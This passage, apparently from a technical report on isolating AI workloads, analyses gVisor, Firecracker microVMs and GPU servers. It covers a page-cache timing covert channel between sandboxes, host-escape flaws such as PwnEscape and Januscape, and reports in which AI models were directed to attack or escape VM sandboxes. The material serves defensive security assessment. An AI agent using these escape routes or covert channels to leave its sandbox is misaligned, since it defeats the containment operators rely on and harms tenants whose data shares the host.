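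gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy excludes attackers who control the sandbox's settings. If someone mounts a host directory in the sandbox and the program reads it, gVisor has worked as intended. The same goes for an administrator who chooses host networking and then suffers an attack through a bug in Linux's network code. The policy also excludes the case in which a sandbox has access to Docker's control socket and the program inside uses it to start an ordinary container. An AI service that lets an agent set its own mounts or network mode would therefore have given away much of the protection, and nobody would record the result as a flaw in gVisor.

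### Timing the shared page cache

gVisor stops Copy Fail's writes to the shared page cache, and Google's bulletin of 30 April 2026 says that containers in GKE Sandbox, which runs on gVisor, were not affected. The exploit needed an AF_ALG socket from the host's kernel. Under gVisor that request goes to the Sentry, which has no copy of the faulty code. Even an attacker who had taken over the Sentry could not create the socket in the default configuration, because the filter does not let the Sentry create new host sockets.

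The cached pages are still shared, however, and a program can learn from them without changing them. A page already in memory comes back much faster than one the kernel has to fetch from disk. If a program reads a page of a shared library and gets it quickly, someone on the machine has probably used that page recently. Abudraham, Chen and colleagues tested whether this timing method works across containers, gVisor sandboxes and virtual machines in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (July 2026).

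Their basic experiment used two sandboxes with access to the same file. In the cold condition, the researchers cleared the cache and timed one sandbox reading a page. In the primed condition, the other sandbox read the page first. They took 10,000 measurements for each condition and environment, using a processor instruction that counts clock cycles and needs no privileges. Primed reads were generally faster in Docker and on both gVisor platforms.

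They then used the difference to send messages. The sender read one of two agreed pages to signal a 0 or a 1, and the receiver timed reads of both to see which was in memory. Because both ends must cooperate, the experiment shows how clear the signal is and how a program could smuggle data to another sandbox, but not how to spy on a neighbour.

To test spying, the team ran WordPress, a program for managing websites, with a MySQL database. They performed each of six actions, such as logging in or publishing a post, 30 times to estimate how often it left each page of the MySQL program file in memory. After a further action, unknown to the classifier, the attacker's container timed access to a selection of those pages. The classifier scored each of the six actions by adding, for every timed page, the logarithm of the page's estimated probability if it was in memory, or of one minus that probability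 if it was not. It chose the action with the highest total. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Abudraham and colleagues' results | Message speed, bits per second | Wrong bits | WordPress actions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 478 | 0% | 99.7% |
| gVisor with systrap | 291 | 2.0% | 97.7% |
| gVisor with KVM | 357 | 0.06% | 49.7% |

Docker's WordPress figure is an upper bound, because there the attacker could ask the kernel directly which pages were in memory and could clear the cache as root. Under gVisor the attacker could use only timing. The KVM result is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute its lower accuracy to noise from virtualization, yet the message test produced far fewer errors on KVM than on systrap. The two tests ran on different machines with different gVisor releases, and the machine for the message test had a hard disk, which is especially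 slow to load pages missing from memory. Accuracy under KVM also ranged from 100% for publishing a post to 0% for adding a user. It would be unsafe to choose the KVM platform as a defence on this evidence.

The WordPress test also gave the attacker help that a real tenant would lack. The researchers cleared the cache from a container that ran under ordinary runc even when everything else ran under gVisor. The container did this by filling memory, which needed no special privileges, but an attacker confined to gVisor would have to fill memory from inside a sandbox, within any memory limit the host had set. Each trial also followed a fixed order of stopping, clearing, restarting, acting and then probing, which a tenant could not impose on a neighbour. Background activity would not necessarily protect the neighbour, though. When the researchers added programs that continuously read large files,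 cold reads slowed far more than primed ones, which strengthened the signal.

gVisor can stop Copy Fail and still allow this timing attack. Copy Fail depended on making the host's kernel do something that no program should be able to make it do, and the Sentry prevents that. The timing attack uses only permitted reads, which the Sentry has to pass on in some form, and the host's kernel correctly keeps the result in memory for the next reader. gVisor stops a neighbour from changing the contents of shared pages but does not hide which of them are in use. gVisor's *Resource Model* already noted that several sandboxes can share the same host memory for a file, and that this does not rule out side channels.

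On an AI server, two tenants who start from the same vLLM image share its Python libraries in the same way, so one might learn which parts of the software the other was using, though the researchers did not test this. The attack would not directly reveal the text of a request or the values of the weights. The obvious remedy is to stop tenants from sharing cached files. In the study's tests on virtual machines, the signal disappeared when storage bypassed the host's page cache or when each machine's disk was on a dedicated block device, but the researchers did not test these settings with gVisor.

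### The record of escapes

gVisor has few published vulnerabilities. The list in releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor* includes the runsc flaw and a bug that let an attacker with root privileges and permission to mount volumes crash a sandbox. Neither lets an attacker inside a sandbox take control of the host.

gVisor's short CVE list is weaker evidence than it looks. Under their reporting policy, gVisor's developers generally assign a CVE number only to a flaw that crosses the sandbox's boundary, is specific to gVisor and does not require the attacker to control the settings. They consider a successful exploit of the Sentry a notable bug, but it doesn't qualify by itself because the filter still confines the attacker. The list therefore omits many bugs that could form the first half of an escape. Linux's developers assign a CVE number to almost any bug fix, so the gap between gVisor's handful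 of entries and Linux's thousands mostly reflects the difference in policy.

Google's bulletins are better evidence, but they show only that an exploit for the host's kernel is often not enough to break out of the sandbox. In each of five bulletins published between 30 April and 14 May 2026, Google reported that GKE Sandbox was unaffected by the Linux kernel flaws covered, which included Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Google Cloud reported the same of a flaw from 2020. Google sells the product, but its explanation that the vulnerable code could not be reached from inside the sandbox is technically sound. These cases do not show how hard it is to find a bug in the Sentry, because an attacker using only these published exploits would not have looked for one.

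gVisor's wide use doesn't show that it can contain an attacker. Engineers at the Chinese company Tencent wrote in April 2026 that they run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents, after more than 74,000 comparisons with ordinary containers. Those comparisons tested whether programs behaved correctly, and the programs were not trying to escape.

### Which attackers gVisor stops

gVisor asks its users to trust the Sentry and Go's runtime, the Gofer, the software that launches the sandbox, and the host's kernel. Hostile code can attack the whole of the Sentry's system call interface, but it reaches the host only through the calls that the Sentry makes on its behalf, plus whatever the processor itself exposes. Code from a malicious model file, or an outsider who has hijacked the inference server, stays in the sandbox unless it can break the Sentry and then something behind it. The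 weights and requests inside the sandbox remain within its reach.

gVisor usually stops a rival tenant who has only an exploit for the host's kernel, so it is a much better choice than a plain container during the weeks when a patch is late. A tenant may still be able to learn what its neighbours are running, as the page cache study shows. gVisor protects less on a GPU server, because it forwards driver calls to the host's own drivers. The host's operator can read the Sentry's memory like that of any other process.

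## MicroVMs: Firecracker and the PwnEscape bug

gVisor imitates Linux, whereas a microVM gives each workload its own copy of the real Linux kernel, inside a virtual machine small enough to start for a single task. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that runs AI agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, described this as "the standard way" to run untrusted code, and offered up to $1 million to researchers who could break its own version. The most serious bug they found, PwnEscape, lay in the host's ordinary networking code, outside both Firecracker and KVM.

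### How a request leaves the guest

Processors with virtualization hardware have a guest mode, in which a kernel has its usual power over its own programs but does not control the physical machine. The processor translates each guest memory address twice, the second time through tables that the host's kernel maintains, so no guest address leads to the memory of the host or another guest. When the guest does something the hardware cannot complete alone, such as notifying a virtual device, the processor leaves guest mode and jumps to KVM.

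KVM handles some of these events itself, including much of the work on memory and interrupts (signals that a device needs attention), and leaves the rest to the VMM. Yibelo, who found PwnEscape, writes in *Firecracker VM Escape* that each virtual processor has its own thread in the Firecracker process. The thread makes a system call to run the guest, and the call returns when Firecracker has something to do.

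Suppose the inference server from the earlier examples reads its configuration file inside a microVM, and the file is not in the guest kernel's page cache. The guest's disk driver writes a request into memory it shares with Firecracker and notifies the virtual disk. Firecracker checks the request, reads the data from a disk image with its own call to the host, and places the data in the guest's memory.

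When the guest sends an answer to a user, Firecracker forwards the network packet largely as the guest wrote it, whereas it reduces a disk request to a plain read at some position. The packet goes to a TAP device, a software network port in the host's kernel. The kernel then parses the packet, decides where to send it and sometimes splits it, so a lot of privileged code processes data the guest chose.

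### Few devices, and a jail for the VMM

Every virtual device is host code that parses requests from the guest. OtterSec's *From virtio-snd 0-Day to Hypervisor Escape* (2026) describes a flaw in QEMU's virtual sound card that let a guest write past the end of a block of host memory. The attacker could not choose the bytes written, and such a bug can usually only cause a crash, but OtterSec turned it into a reliable escape.

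Firecracker emulates few devices and has no sound card. Agache and colleagues described a network card, a disk, a serial port and a partial keyboard controller, and Amazon has since added a few more. Cloud Hypervisor, another small VMM, supports a wider range, including GPU passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU. Both are written in Rust, which, like Go, rules out most memory errors.

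Some errors remain because Rust's checks do not cover code that programmers mark as unsafe. AWS's April bulletin *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a write outside the permitted memory in Firecracker's code for PCI, an optional, faster way to connect virtual devices. A guest user with root could crash Firecracker. Running code on the host required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. A service that lets customers supply their own kernel would meet that condition. Amazon said none of its services were affected.

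A program called the jailer is meant to limit what a guest can do if it takes over Firecracker. It starts Firecracker under an unprivileged account, in its own namespaces and in a directory tree that holds only the files the microVM needs, with cgroups to limit its resources. A seccomp filter restricts Firecracker to a short list of host calls. Amazon thus puts a kind of container around its VMM for the same reason gVisor's developers put a filter around the Sentry.

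Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs containers inside virtual machines. Kubernetes requests a container as usual, but Kata's runtime replaces runc. The runtime starts a virtual machine with QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor or Firecracker and boots a small Linux kernel in it, and an agent program in the guest sets up the container. Containers in the same Kubernetes pod share a virtual machine, so only namespaces separate them from each other. Kata can also share host directories with the guest through an extra host program, which then becomes part of the TCB.

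To keep the host safe, a microVM operator therefore relies on the processor's virtualization hardware, KVM, the VMM and the software that launches the VMM. The operator also relies on the host kernel code that forwards packets and stores data for the guest's virtual devices.

### Vercel's challenge

The challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026 and paid up to $50,000 per report. Researchers had to demonstrate each flaw live. Vercel runs customers' code in a container inside each microVM, but it treats that container as a convenience for developers, so the rules excluded container escapes that reached only the guest. Vercel assumed an attacker with root in the container and full control of the guest kernel. Before the challenge, its chief technology officer had used an open-weight AI model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest kernel and wrote a program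 to send it many test inputs, but did not escape.

Vercel treated the network as a separate boundary. A filter on the host checks each outgoing connection against a list of permitted destinations, and an agent that gets around it can leak data without leaving the microVM. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that the security start-up AIR had found a flaw in how the filter handled digital certificates that made such a bypass possible.

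Paulos Yibelo and colleagues at the security company pwn.ai searched the host for flaws. They reasoned, Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape*, that a guest influences a whole host operating system, including its virtual networking and packet filters, so an escape need not involve the hypervisor (here, KVM and the VMM). They found a flaw within three days. Yibelo says it was the only finding that Vercel's final tally rated as critical.

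### The cause of PwnEscape

A packet carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest may send a packet with the checksum unfinished and attach two values that specify where the calculation starts and where to write the result. The host's kernel or a physical network card finishes the checksum later. As Yibelo points out, these values control a write into the packet's memory, so they must stay valid at every stage until the write happens.

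They did not. When a packet arrives, a header for the local network still precedes its IPv4 header, which holds the internet addresses. A position that lies past the IPv4 header when counted from the start of the packet can fall inside that header when counted from the end of the local one. An attacker could therefore make the kernel write the checksum over a header it had already checked and accepted.

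An IPv4 header includes its own length. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* describes a 28-byte test packet with a 20-byte header. The misplaced write changed the length recorded in the header to 60 bytes. When the kernel later split the packet, it copied 60 bytes, the last 32 of which came from host memory next to the packet. Those 32 bytes went out in packets that the attacker could read, and the attacker could repeat the process.

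gVisor's developers had objected to older sandboxes because a program could change a system call's arguments between the check and the use. PwnEscape has the same structure, except that here the kernel itself made the change, on instructions from the guest.

In the lab, Yibelo's team went on to change selected parts of the host kernel's memory. It then altered the saved state of a Firecracker thread so that the thread ran a function of the attacker's choice. The accepted fix makes the kernel drop packets whose checksum would be written into the IPv4 header. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the responsible developer, Michael S. Tsirkin, regards this as an additional safeguard and that a fuller check of incoming packet metadata is still to come, so related bugs may remain.

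### Conditions and affected systems

PwnEscape requires code running in a guest, a virtual network card that passes packets to an unpatched Linux host, and control over the checksum values. An attacker can't exploit it just by sending packets to a Linux server over the internet. According to iTnews, the Linux kernel's CVE team scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed that an attacker needs some privileges in the guest. The higher score fits an agent sandbox, where the customer usually has root from the start, while the lower score fits an intruder who has hijacked an ordinary program, since the guest's kernel normally sets the checksum values.

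Gerke traces the fault to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. Amazon listed kernels 4.4 to 6.18 as affected, but kernel developers also put the fix into version 7.2.11, so newer kernels had the bug too. The fix entered the main Linux code on 14 October 2026. Debian, Amazon Linux and Proxmox shipped corrected kernels, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs at the end of the month. Customers could not fix the bug from inside a guest because the faulty code was in the host's kernel. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the hosting company Netcup began restarting its servers and Hetzner installed a temporary packet filter.

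Amazon said on 15 October that its EC2 (virtual machine), Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected. That statement covers the hosts that Amazon manages. Vercel runs Firecracker itself on whole physical servers rented from EC2, and an operator in that position has to patch its own host kernel and restart.

The researchers demonstrated the host memory leak on Vercel's production servers, but took complete control only on their own laboratory machines. According to iTnews, those machines ran Firecracker 1.16.1 as root and without its jailer, which operators should not do in production. Under the jailer, the hijacked thread would have had an unprivileged account and few permitted system calls.

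The demonstration therefore does not show an escape from a properly configured Firecracker host. But the jailer is a weaker defence against PwnEscape than against a bug in Firecracker, because the host's kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions and the attacker could already change parts of that kernel's memory, so the jailer may not contain PwnEscape on an unpatched host.

### Three flaws in KVM

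Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* at first reported PwnEscape as a flaw in KVM, citing Vercel's chief executive. KVM did have serious flaws of its own in 2026. Hyunwoo Kim, who also disclosed Dirty Frag, found two of them.

*Januscape* (Kim, 2026) describes a roughly 16-year-old bug in KVM's memory management for Intel and AMD processors. It matters when the host offers nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. The processor's second address translation is then not enough, so KVM falls back on older code that maintains combined translation tables in software. That code could reuse a table page for the wrong purpose because it compared only the page's address. The one-line fix also compares the page's role.

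According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the attack requires root inside the guest and nested virtualization. Customers commonly have root on rented machines, but the operator decides whether to allow nested virtualization. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, told Ubuntu users that they could turn nested virtualization off until a patch arrived, and that customers of cloud providers that do not allow it were not affected.

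Zapscape, the other flaw on Intel and AMD hosts, also needs nested virtualization. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* describes a demonstration in which the guest created a file owned by root on the host. Disabling nested virtualization breaks services that depend on it. iximiuz Labs' hands-on course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* became unavailable because its provider did this after the year's flaws. A sandbox company that starts microVMs inside rented virtual machines would lose its whole product if its provider did the same, whereas one that rents physical servers, as Vercel does, can do without the feature.

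Kim's *ITScape* describes a race between operations in KVM's emulation of the Arm interrupt controller that let a guest run commands as root on the host. The bug affects only Arm processors and does not depend on nested virtualization. As far as Kim knows, this was the first published escape from KVM on Arm.

Firecracker's small number of devices gave little protection against ITScape. According to *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, a technical analysis posted to a forum, Firecracker has exposed the vulnerable interrupt component to every Arm guest since version 1.13, whether or not PCI is switched on, because its new PCI support needed it. The bug that Amazon disclosed in April was also in the PCI support and also began with version 1.13, but it exposed only users who had switched PCI on.

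| Flaw | Faulty code on the host | What the attacker needs | What researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwnEscape | IPv4 networking | Control of the guest's packet metadata | Memory leak on production hosts; root on a laboratory host |
| Januscape | KVM, Intel and AMD | Root in the guest; nested virtualization | Host crash with public code; an escape in a Google contest |
| Zapscape | KVM, Intel and AMD | Nested virtualization | A file owned by root on the host |
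| ITScape | KVM, Arm | Control of the guest kernel | Commands as root on the host |
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker's PCI code | Root in the guest; PCI switched on | Crash; code execution possible under further conditions |

### A flaw in the guest kernel alone

None of these five flaws is a bug in the guest's own kernel. *Dirty Frag*, a forum post named after the bug, reports a test of the same public exploit in two settings. In a Docker container with a seccomp filter, an unprivileged user became root in under two seconds and could read the host kernel's start-up settings. In a Firecracker microVM with an unpatched guest kernel, where the testers gave the program root and full privileges from the start, the exploit also worked but did not reach the host.

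That exploit was not written to attack Firecracker, so the test provides little evidence of how strong Firecracker is. It does confirm E2B's argument about Copy Fail that the damage stays within the guest's own kernel.

A guest kernel bug can still help an attacker as a first step, because Januscape, ITScape and the Firecracker flaw all require root or control of the kernel inside the guest. An outsider who hijacks an inference server usually starts with neither, so patching the guest kernel makes the attack harder. Patching doesn't hinder a tenant who is given root in the sandbox.

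### Did microVMs fail?

Cybernews introduced PwnEscape with the claim that KVM virtual machines "were never truly isolated". *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, provides the best experimental support for such pessimism, and Schneier endorsed its conclusion. An engineer at the company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape the virtual machine that the engineer normally used as a sandbox, and it escaped three times. It first used recently disclosed bugs in the host's kernel. After the engineer installed every update, it used disclosed bugs whose fixes had not reached the distribution's packages, or that nobody had classed as security problems. After the engineer rebuilt the VMM and its supporting libraries from the latest source code, the model found several previously unknown flaws.

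That VMM was QEMU on a developer's Linux machine. Switching to Firecracker would remove most of QEMU's device code, and with it many opportunities to find new flaws, but it would leave the host's kernel, where the model found its first escape. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary desktop virtual machine to contain a capable agent, and weaker evidence against relying on a microVM on a promptly patched server.

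Defenders of microVMs reply that kernel bugs are far more common than escapes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel in October and obtained 948 working exploits that turn an ordinary user into root, for about $1,279 each. A container's restrictions would block some of them, but any that got through would threaten the host directly. By comparison, the table above has five entries for most of a year, and each depends on a processor type, a setting or control of the guest. Prices also suggest that escapes are rarer. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for a Linux exploit of the kind OpenAI produced, while Google paid Kim $250,000 for Januscape.

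The comparison makes microVMs look somewhat better than it should, because the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look. OpenAI searched for ways to become root on a desktop system, and a search of the same size aimed at KVM and virtual networking might find considerably more flaws that affect microVMs. PwnEscape suggests as much, since Yibelo's team spent under $700 on access to the AI model that did most of the code analysis, though that figure excludes the time of the people who directed the work. Adel Ka, an engineer at Perplexity AI, rediscovered the bug with an AI assistant in under two hours, given a hint about where to look.

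The reply is still right about the choice between a container and a microVM. A microVM leaves the attacker only KVM, a few devices and the code behind them to attack, and Vercel's challenge, which offered a large reward, produced one critical result in two weeks. The pessimists are right that one microVM can't be relied on to keep a determined attacker from something very valuable on the same host. Neither Cybernews nor Clubic knew of any malicious use of PwnEscape, but the bug had been in Linux for 18 years, and a host stayed exposed until its operator patched and restarted it.

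### What an attacker still has to break

Hostile code from a model file, or an outsider who hijacks the inference server, can take over the whole guest, including its kernel, but remains confined to it. Either could copy any weights and requests in that guest and send them wherever the host's network rules allow. To reach another customer's machine, the attacker needs a flaw in KVM, in the VMM's devices or in the host code that handles the guest's packets and disk. A rival tenant also needs such a flaw, but starts with root in its own guest and has unlimited attempts, so fast host patching matters most where tenants share a server. The host's operator can access the guest without exploiting a flaw, as with a container.

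## How much of the host each level exposes: a 2026 measurement

The flaws described so far were found one at a time, on different machines, so they don't show how the levels compare. In May 2026 Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same probes against five sandbox products on one physical server. Three of the products use microVMs: E2B runs on Firecracker, arrakis on Cloud Hypervisor, and microsandbox on libkrun, a small VMM built as a library. The other two are gVisor and Daytona, which starts ordinary containers with runc. The researchers tested the self-hosted versions of E2B and Daytona, which may differ from the hosted services.

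### What the probes measure

The researchers' sandbox model has four layers, numbered from the bottom up. Layer 1 is the host's kernel, layer 2 is the mediator (the VMM, gVisor's Sentry or runc), layer 3 is the kernel that answers the program's system calls, and layer 4 is the untrusted program. In gVisor, the Sentry fills layers 2 and 3, while in a container the host's kernel is both layer 1 and layer 3.

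For the host-side measurements, the researchers ran a heavy workload in each sandbox and used strace, which records a process's system calls, to list the different host calls that resulted. They also counted the calls that the seccomp filters permit, whether or not the workload used them.

Other probes run at layer 4, where an attacker's program would be. One tries 14 operations that past kernel exploits relied on, which the researchers call primitives. Most are system calls, such as io_uring_setup, which creates a queue for submitting file and network requests in bulk. Others open device files such as /dev/kvm, through which programs control KVM, or write to sensitive kernel settings. Another 28 probes read system information, such as the processor model and the disks' serial numbers, and check whether it matches the host's.

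| Product and engine | Different host calls observed | Host calls the filter allows | Primitives reachable, of 14 | Kernel that answered the primitives | Host details leaked, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 | 7 | Guest's | 0 |
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads | 12 | Guest's | 1 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 25 | No filter | 11 | Guest's | 0 |
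| gVisor | 41 | 84 | 5 | Sentry | 2 |
| Daytona (runc) | 62 | No filter | 11 | Host's | 10 |

### Which kernel each figure describes

The first two columns of figures describe the host's kernel. The microVM products caused the fewest kinds of host call and the container the most, but the counts cover only the calls that one workload triggered. An attacker in Daytona's container can try all of Linux's more than 400 system calls. An attacker in E2B's guest must take over Firecracker before choosing any of its host calls, and the filter would then limit the attacker to 55 of them.

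For microsandbox, the 25 observed calls are a poor measure of exposure at that second stage. It had no filter, so an attacker who took over libkrun could make any host call, and libkrun ran as the host's root account with every Linux capability. E2B's Firecracker also ran as root with every capability, although Amazon's jailer is designed to prevent that. Of the seven Linux restrictions the researchers checked on Firecracker, only the seccomp filter and a setting that stops a process from gaining new privileges were in force.

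Cloud Hypervisor's count of eight probably understates how much of the host it exposes. Its default disk code uses io_uring, which passes requests through shared memory, so strace does not record each one as a separate system call.

In a microVM, the guest's own kernel handles the primitives, so arrakis's 12 and Daytona's 11 are not comparable, and arrakis does not expose more of the host than a container does. The Copy Fail bug had already shown the difference. It did not affect E2B's sandboxes, while Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) described how it had affected the company's infrastructure and how the company had responded.

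gVisor's 5 measures how much of Linux the Sentry imitates. A program that calls io_uring_setup there gets an error because the Sentry does not offer the feature. That removes a target, but it also breaks software that needs io_uring. Andronchik and Lokhmakov nevertheless count the 5 in favour of gVisor's resistance to escapes and the 12 against arrakis's, which gives a guest-side measurement more weight than it can bear.

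In arrakis, an ordinary program could open and query /dev/kvm, which reported support for a virtual machine with up to six processors. The researchers did not create one. A working /dev/kvm in a guest means that the host offers nested virtualization, the feature through which Januscape and Zapscape both attack the host's KVM. Januscape also requires root in the guest, which the default arrakis user has.

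Daytona is a poor example of containers in general because it starts each one in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default seccomp and AppArmor profiles. Under Docker's default seccomp filter, which permits 361 system calls unconditionally, the container would still have been far more exposed than the other products, but some of the primitives might have failed.

Being able to reach a primitive also doesn't mean a program can exploit it. On a fully patched kernel, a program may reach io_uring and find no flaw to exploit. The list of 14 primitives can also understate exposure. It omits AF_ALG, so a sandbox could have blocked all 14 and still been vulnerable to Copy Fail.

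The leaks mostly help an attacker choose an exploit. Daytona revealed the host's kernel version and the processor's microcode revision, which together indicate which fixes the machine is missing. It also revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks, which two containers could compare to discover that they share a server. But the number of leaks doesn't measure how strong the isolation is, because arrakis's single leak came from a setting that an operator can change, and gVisor's two came from files for which the Sentry doesn't yet provide substitute content.

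Besides attacks between tenants and side channels, the study left out GPUs, so none of these figures include the host's GPU driver.

### Few calls can run a lot of host code

*SideKernel* defends microVMs on the ground that "the host's kernel is not reachable" from inside them. This is true of the guest program's system calls, but the guest's activity still makes host code run, and counting calls does not show how much. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) measured that code directly.

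The team used lcov, a tool that reports which lines of source code have run, on a Linux kernel with 806,318 lines. They ran processor, network, memory and file-writing benchmarks for ten minutes each on the bare host, in a container, in gVisor's KVM mode and in Firecracker. To exclude background activity, they also recorded an idle machine and counted only lines that ran more often during the benchmark.

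| Platform in 2020 | Host calls permitted, of about 350 | Host kernel lines that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Bare host, no isolation | All | 63,163 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |
| Container | All but 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 |

Firecracker could make only 36 kinds of system call, yet it ran about 85% as many lines of host code as the container, partly because a single call can run a lot of code. Firecracker runs its guest by repeating one call to KVM, and in the processor benchmark this ran about 6,000 lines of KVM's code for x86 processors, against 16 for the container. In the network benchmark, the host ran about 12,400 lines of networking code for Firecracker, because it still had to receive and forward the guest's packets, and about 20,400 for the container. PwnEscape was later found in the host code that handles such packets.

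gVisor shows that making a call less often does not remove the code behind it. In the memory benchmark, the container called the kernel's memory-mapping function more than a million times and gVisor 5,382 times, since the Sentry takes memory from the host in 16-megabyte pieces. The lines that ran were nearly the same. This matters for speed, but an attacker with a bug in those lines may need to reach them only once.

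Like van Rijn and Rellermeyer's benchmarks, the table cannot rank the platforms by safety, because a program on the bare host ran the fewest lines and had no isolation. The team called its results only a hint about security and wanted tests with richer workloads. Firecracker's filter has since grown from 36 calls to 55, and gVisor's from 53 to 84.

### Published flaws and the meaning of zero

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the vulnerabilities published for each engine in the two years to 20 May 2026. They looked at fuzzing too, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find those that make it fail.

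| Engine | Published flaws | Classed as escapes | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 test programs, compiled but not run |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous |
| runc | 4 | 4 | Two narrow tests |

Linux itself had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period.

The number of escapes depends on how the researchers sorted the flaws. One of Firecracker's two is the PCI bug that Amazon disclosed in April. The other, CVE-2026-1386, was in the jailer, which followed links planted in its folder and so could overwrite files elsewhere on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) advises operators who cannot upgrade to let only trusted users into that folder, which suggests an attacker who already has an account on the host rather than code inside a microVM. Both bugs were in Firecracker's own code, although Andronchik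 and Lokhmakov conclude that they were in parts of the host's kernel that Firecracker's filter still allows. The size of the filter therefore could not have predicted them.

libkrun's zero is the least informative figure in the table. Its project runs no public fuzzer, and the researchers found no academic study of its security, so few people may have looked for flaws. They left it out of their ranking for that reason. A zero can also disappear overnight. Cloud Hypervisor's only escape, a memory error in its virtual disk, became public on 14 May, six days before the count closed.

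That bug also shows that a fuzzer has to be run to be useful. Cloud Hypervisor already had one for its virtual disk, but when the code changed, the project only checked that the fuzzer compiled. A member of the Qubes OS security team found the bug by reading the code.

Google's continuous fuzzing of gVisor is better evidence than gVisor's low count because it shows that someone is searching for flaws, though not that few remain. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced five flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor back to their fixes and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. That is weak evidence about fuzzing either way, because developers may have fixed the flaws that fuzzers found without requesting CVE numbers. Over a longer period, gVisor's record includes a 2018 gap in its filter that let a sandbox rename files on the host.

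None of the three microVM engines has a continuous public fuzzer. Amazon may well fuzz Firecracker privately, but an operator choosing a microVM can't check that.

### Patch delay

Attackers can learn where a bug was from its published fix, so a server becomes easier to attack from the fix's release until its operator installs it. The maintainers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor normally release a fix and announce the bug together, so their delay appears to be zero. They choose when to announce, however, so this does not show how long they took to fix the bug. Most of the delay that Andronchik and Lokhmakov could measure came after the release, from products that bundle an engine and then fail to update it.

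arrakis is the clearest case. Its developers fixed the version of Cloud Hypervisor at 44.0 on 4 February 2025 and had not changed it 471 days later, after 12 newer releases. One of those releases had repaired a leak of host data 90 days earlier. Another had repaired the virtual disk error a week earlier.

The researchers also reported that E2B's self-hosted version had used the same build of Firecracker 1.14.1 for 399 days, since 17 April 2025. That cannot be right, because the project published version 1.14.1 on 20 January 2026, according to Firecracker's *Releases*. The most likely explanation is a misread year, which would mean the build had been the default for 34 days, not 399. The researchers were also unsure whether the build contained the fix for the jailer flaw, but AWS lists 1.14.1 as a fixed version.

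The other finding about E2B, which does not depend on that date, is that the default build still lacked the fix for the PCI bug 44 days after the fix was released. The bug affects only operators who switch PCI on. E2B's hosted service may have been further ahead, because under the instructions in *fc-versions*, staff give a new build to some users, then to all of them, and change the public default last.

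Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five but no patch delay for runc, because its standard installation uses Docker's own packages, which included every runc fix from the period. An operator who instead installed runc from Ubuntu 24.04's package archive would have had the same level of isolation but three unfixed escapes from November 2025. Ubuntu declined to fix them because it judged the changes too intrusive for that release.

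gVisor reverses the usual order. For four recent flaws, Google shipped the fix between 165 and 458 days before the CVE entry appeared. The researchers treat this as an advantage, and it is one for operators who install every release. An operator who upgrades only when a CVE appears could stay exposed for more than a year, while anyone reading gVisor's public source code could work out what the change had repaired.

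The researchers excluded the host's kernel from the measured delays because its developers assign CVE numbers after releasing fixes. The researchers also assumed that a host kernel bug could let an attacker escape a microVM only if the VMM had a flaw of its own. PwnEscape disproved that five months later, and updating Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor did not fix it.

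## Customers sharing a GPU server: the NVIDIAScape flaw

The 2026 measurements left out GPUs, which add a lot of privileged code to a host. Many GPU clouds run customers' own container images on servers shared with other customers. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw, NVIDIAScape, that let anyone who supplied such an image take over the whole server while the container was starting.

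### What a GPU adds to the trusted computing base

A program running a model submits most of its arithmetic to the GPU without making system calls, by writing the work to memory that the GPU reads directly. The NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel prepares for this by reserving GPU memory, creating the queues through which the program submits work, and maintaining the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program's work can use. The program requests all of this through ioctl commands, whose data layouts NVIDIA defines.

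A container's seccomp filter gives little protection here. Docker's default filter allows ioctl because ordinary programs need it too. A filter can check a command's number, but the command's data usually sits behind a pointer, which the filter can't follow. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the layout of that data can change arbitrarily between NVIDIA driver releases, so any tool that inspects the commands has to know the layouts for every driver version in use.

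The other addition is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. A GPU program needs NVIDIA's libraries as well as its kernel driver, and the two must match. Someone building an image can't know which driver a server will have, so the toolkit adds the host's libraries and device files to each container as it starts. It runs with the host's privileges, so it is part of the TCB even though it finishes before the customer's program runs.

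### The flaw

Container runtimes follow a common standard that lets other software register hooks, which are commands the runtime runs at fixed points while it starts a container. The toolkit registered several hooks, including one that ran as a privileged process on the host and adjusted the libraries for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running general programs on its GPUs.

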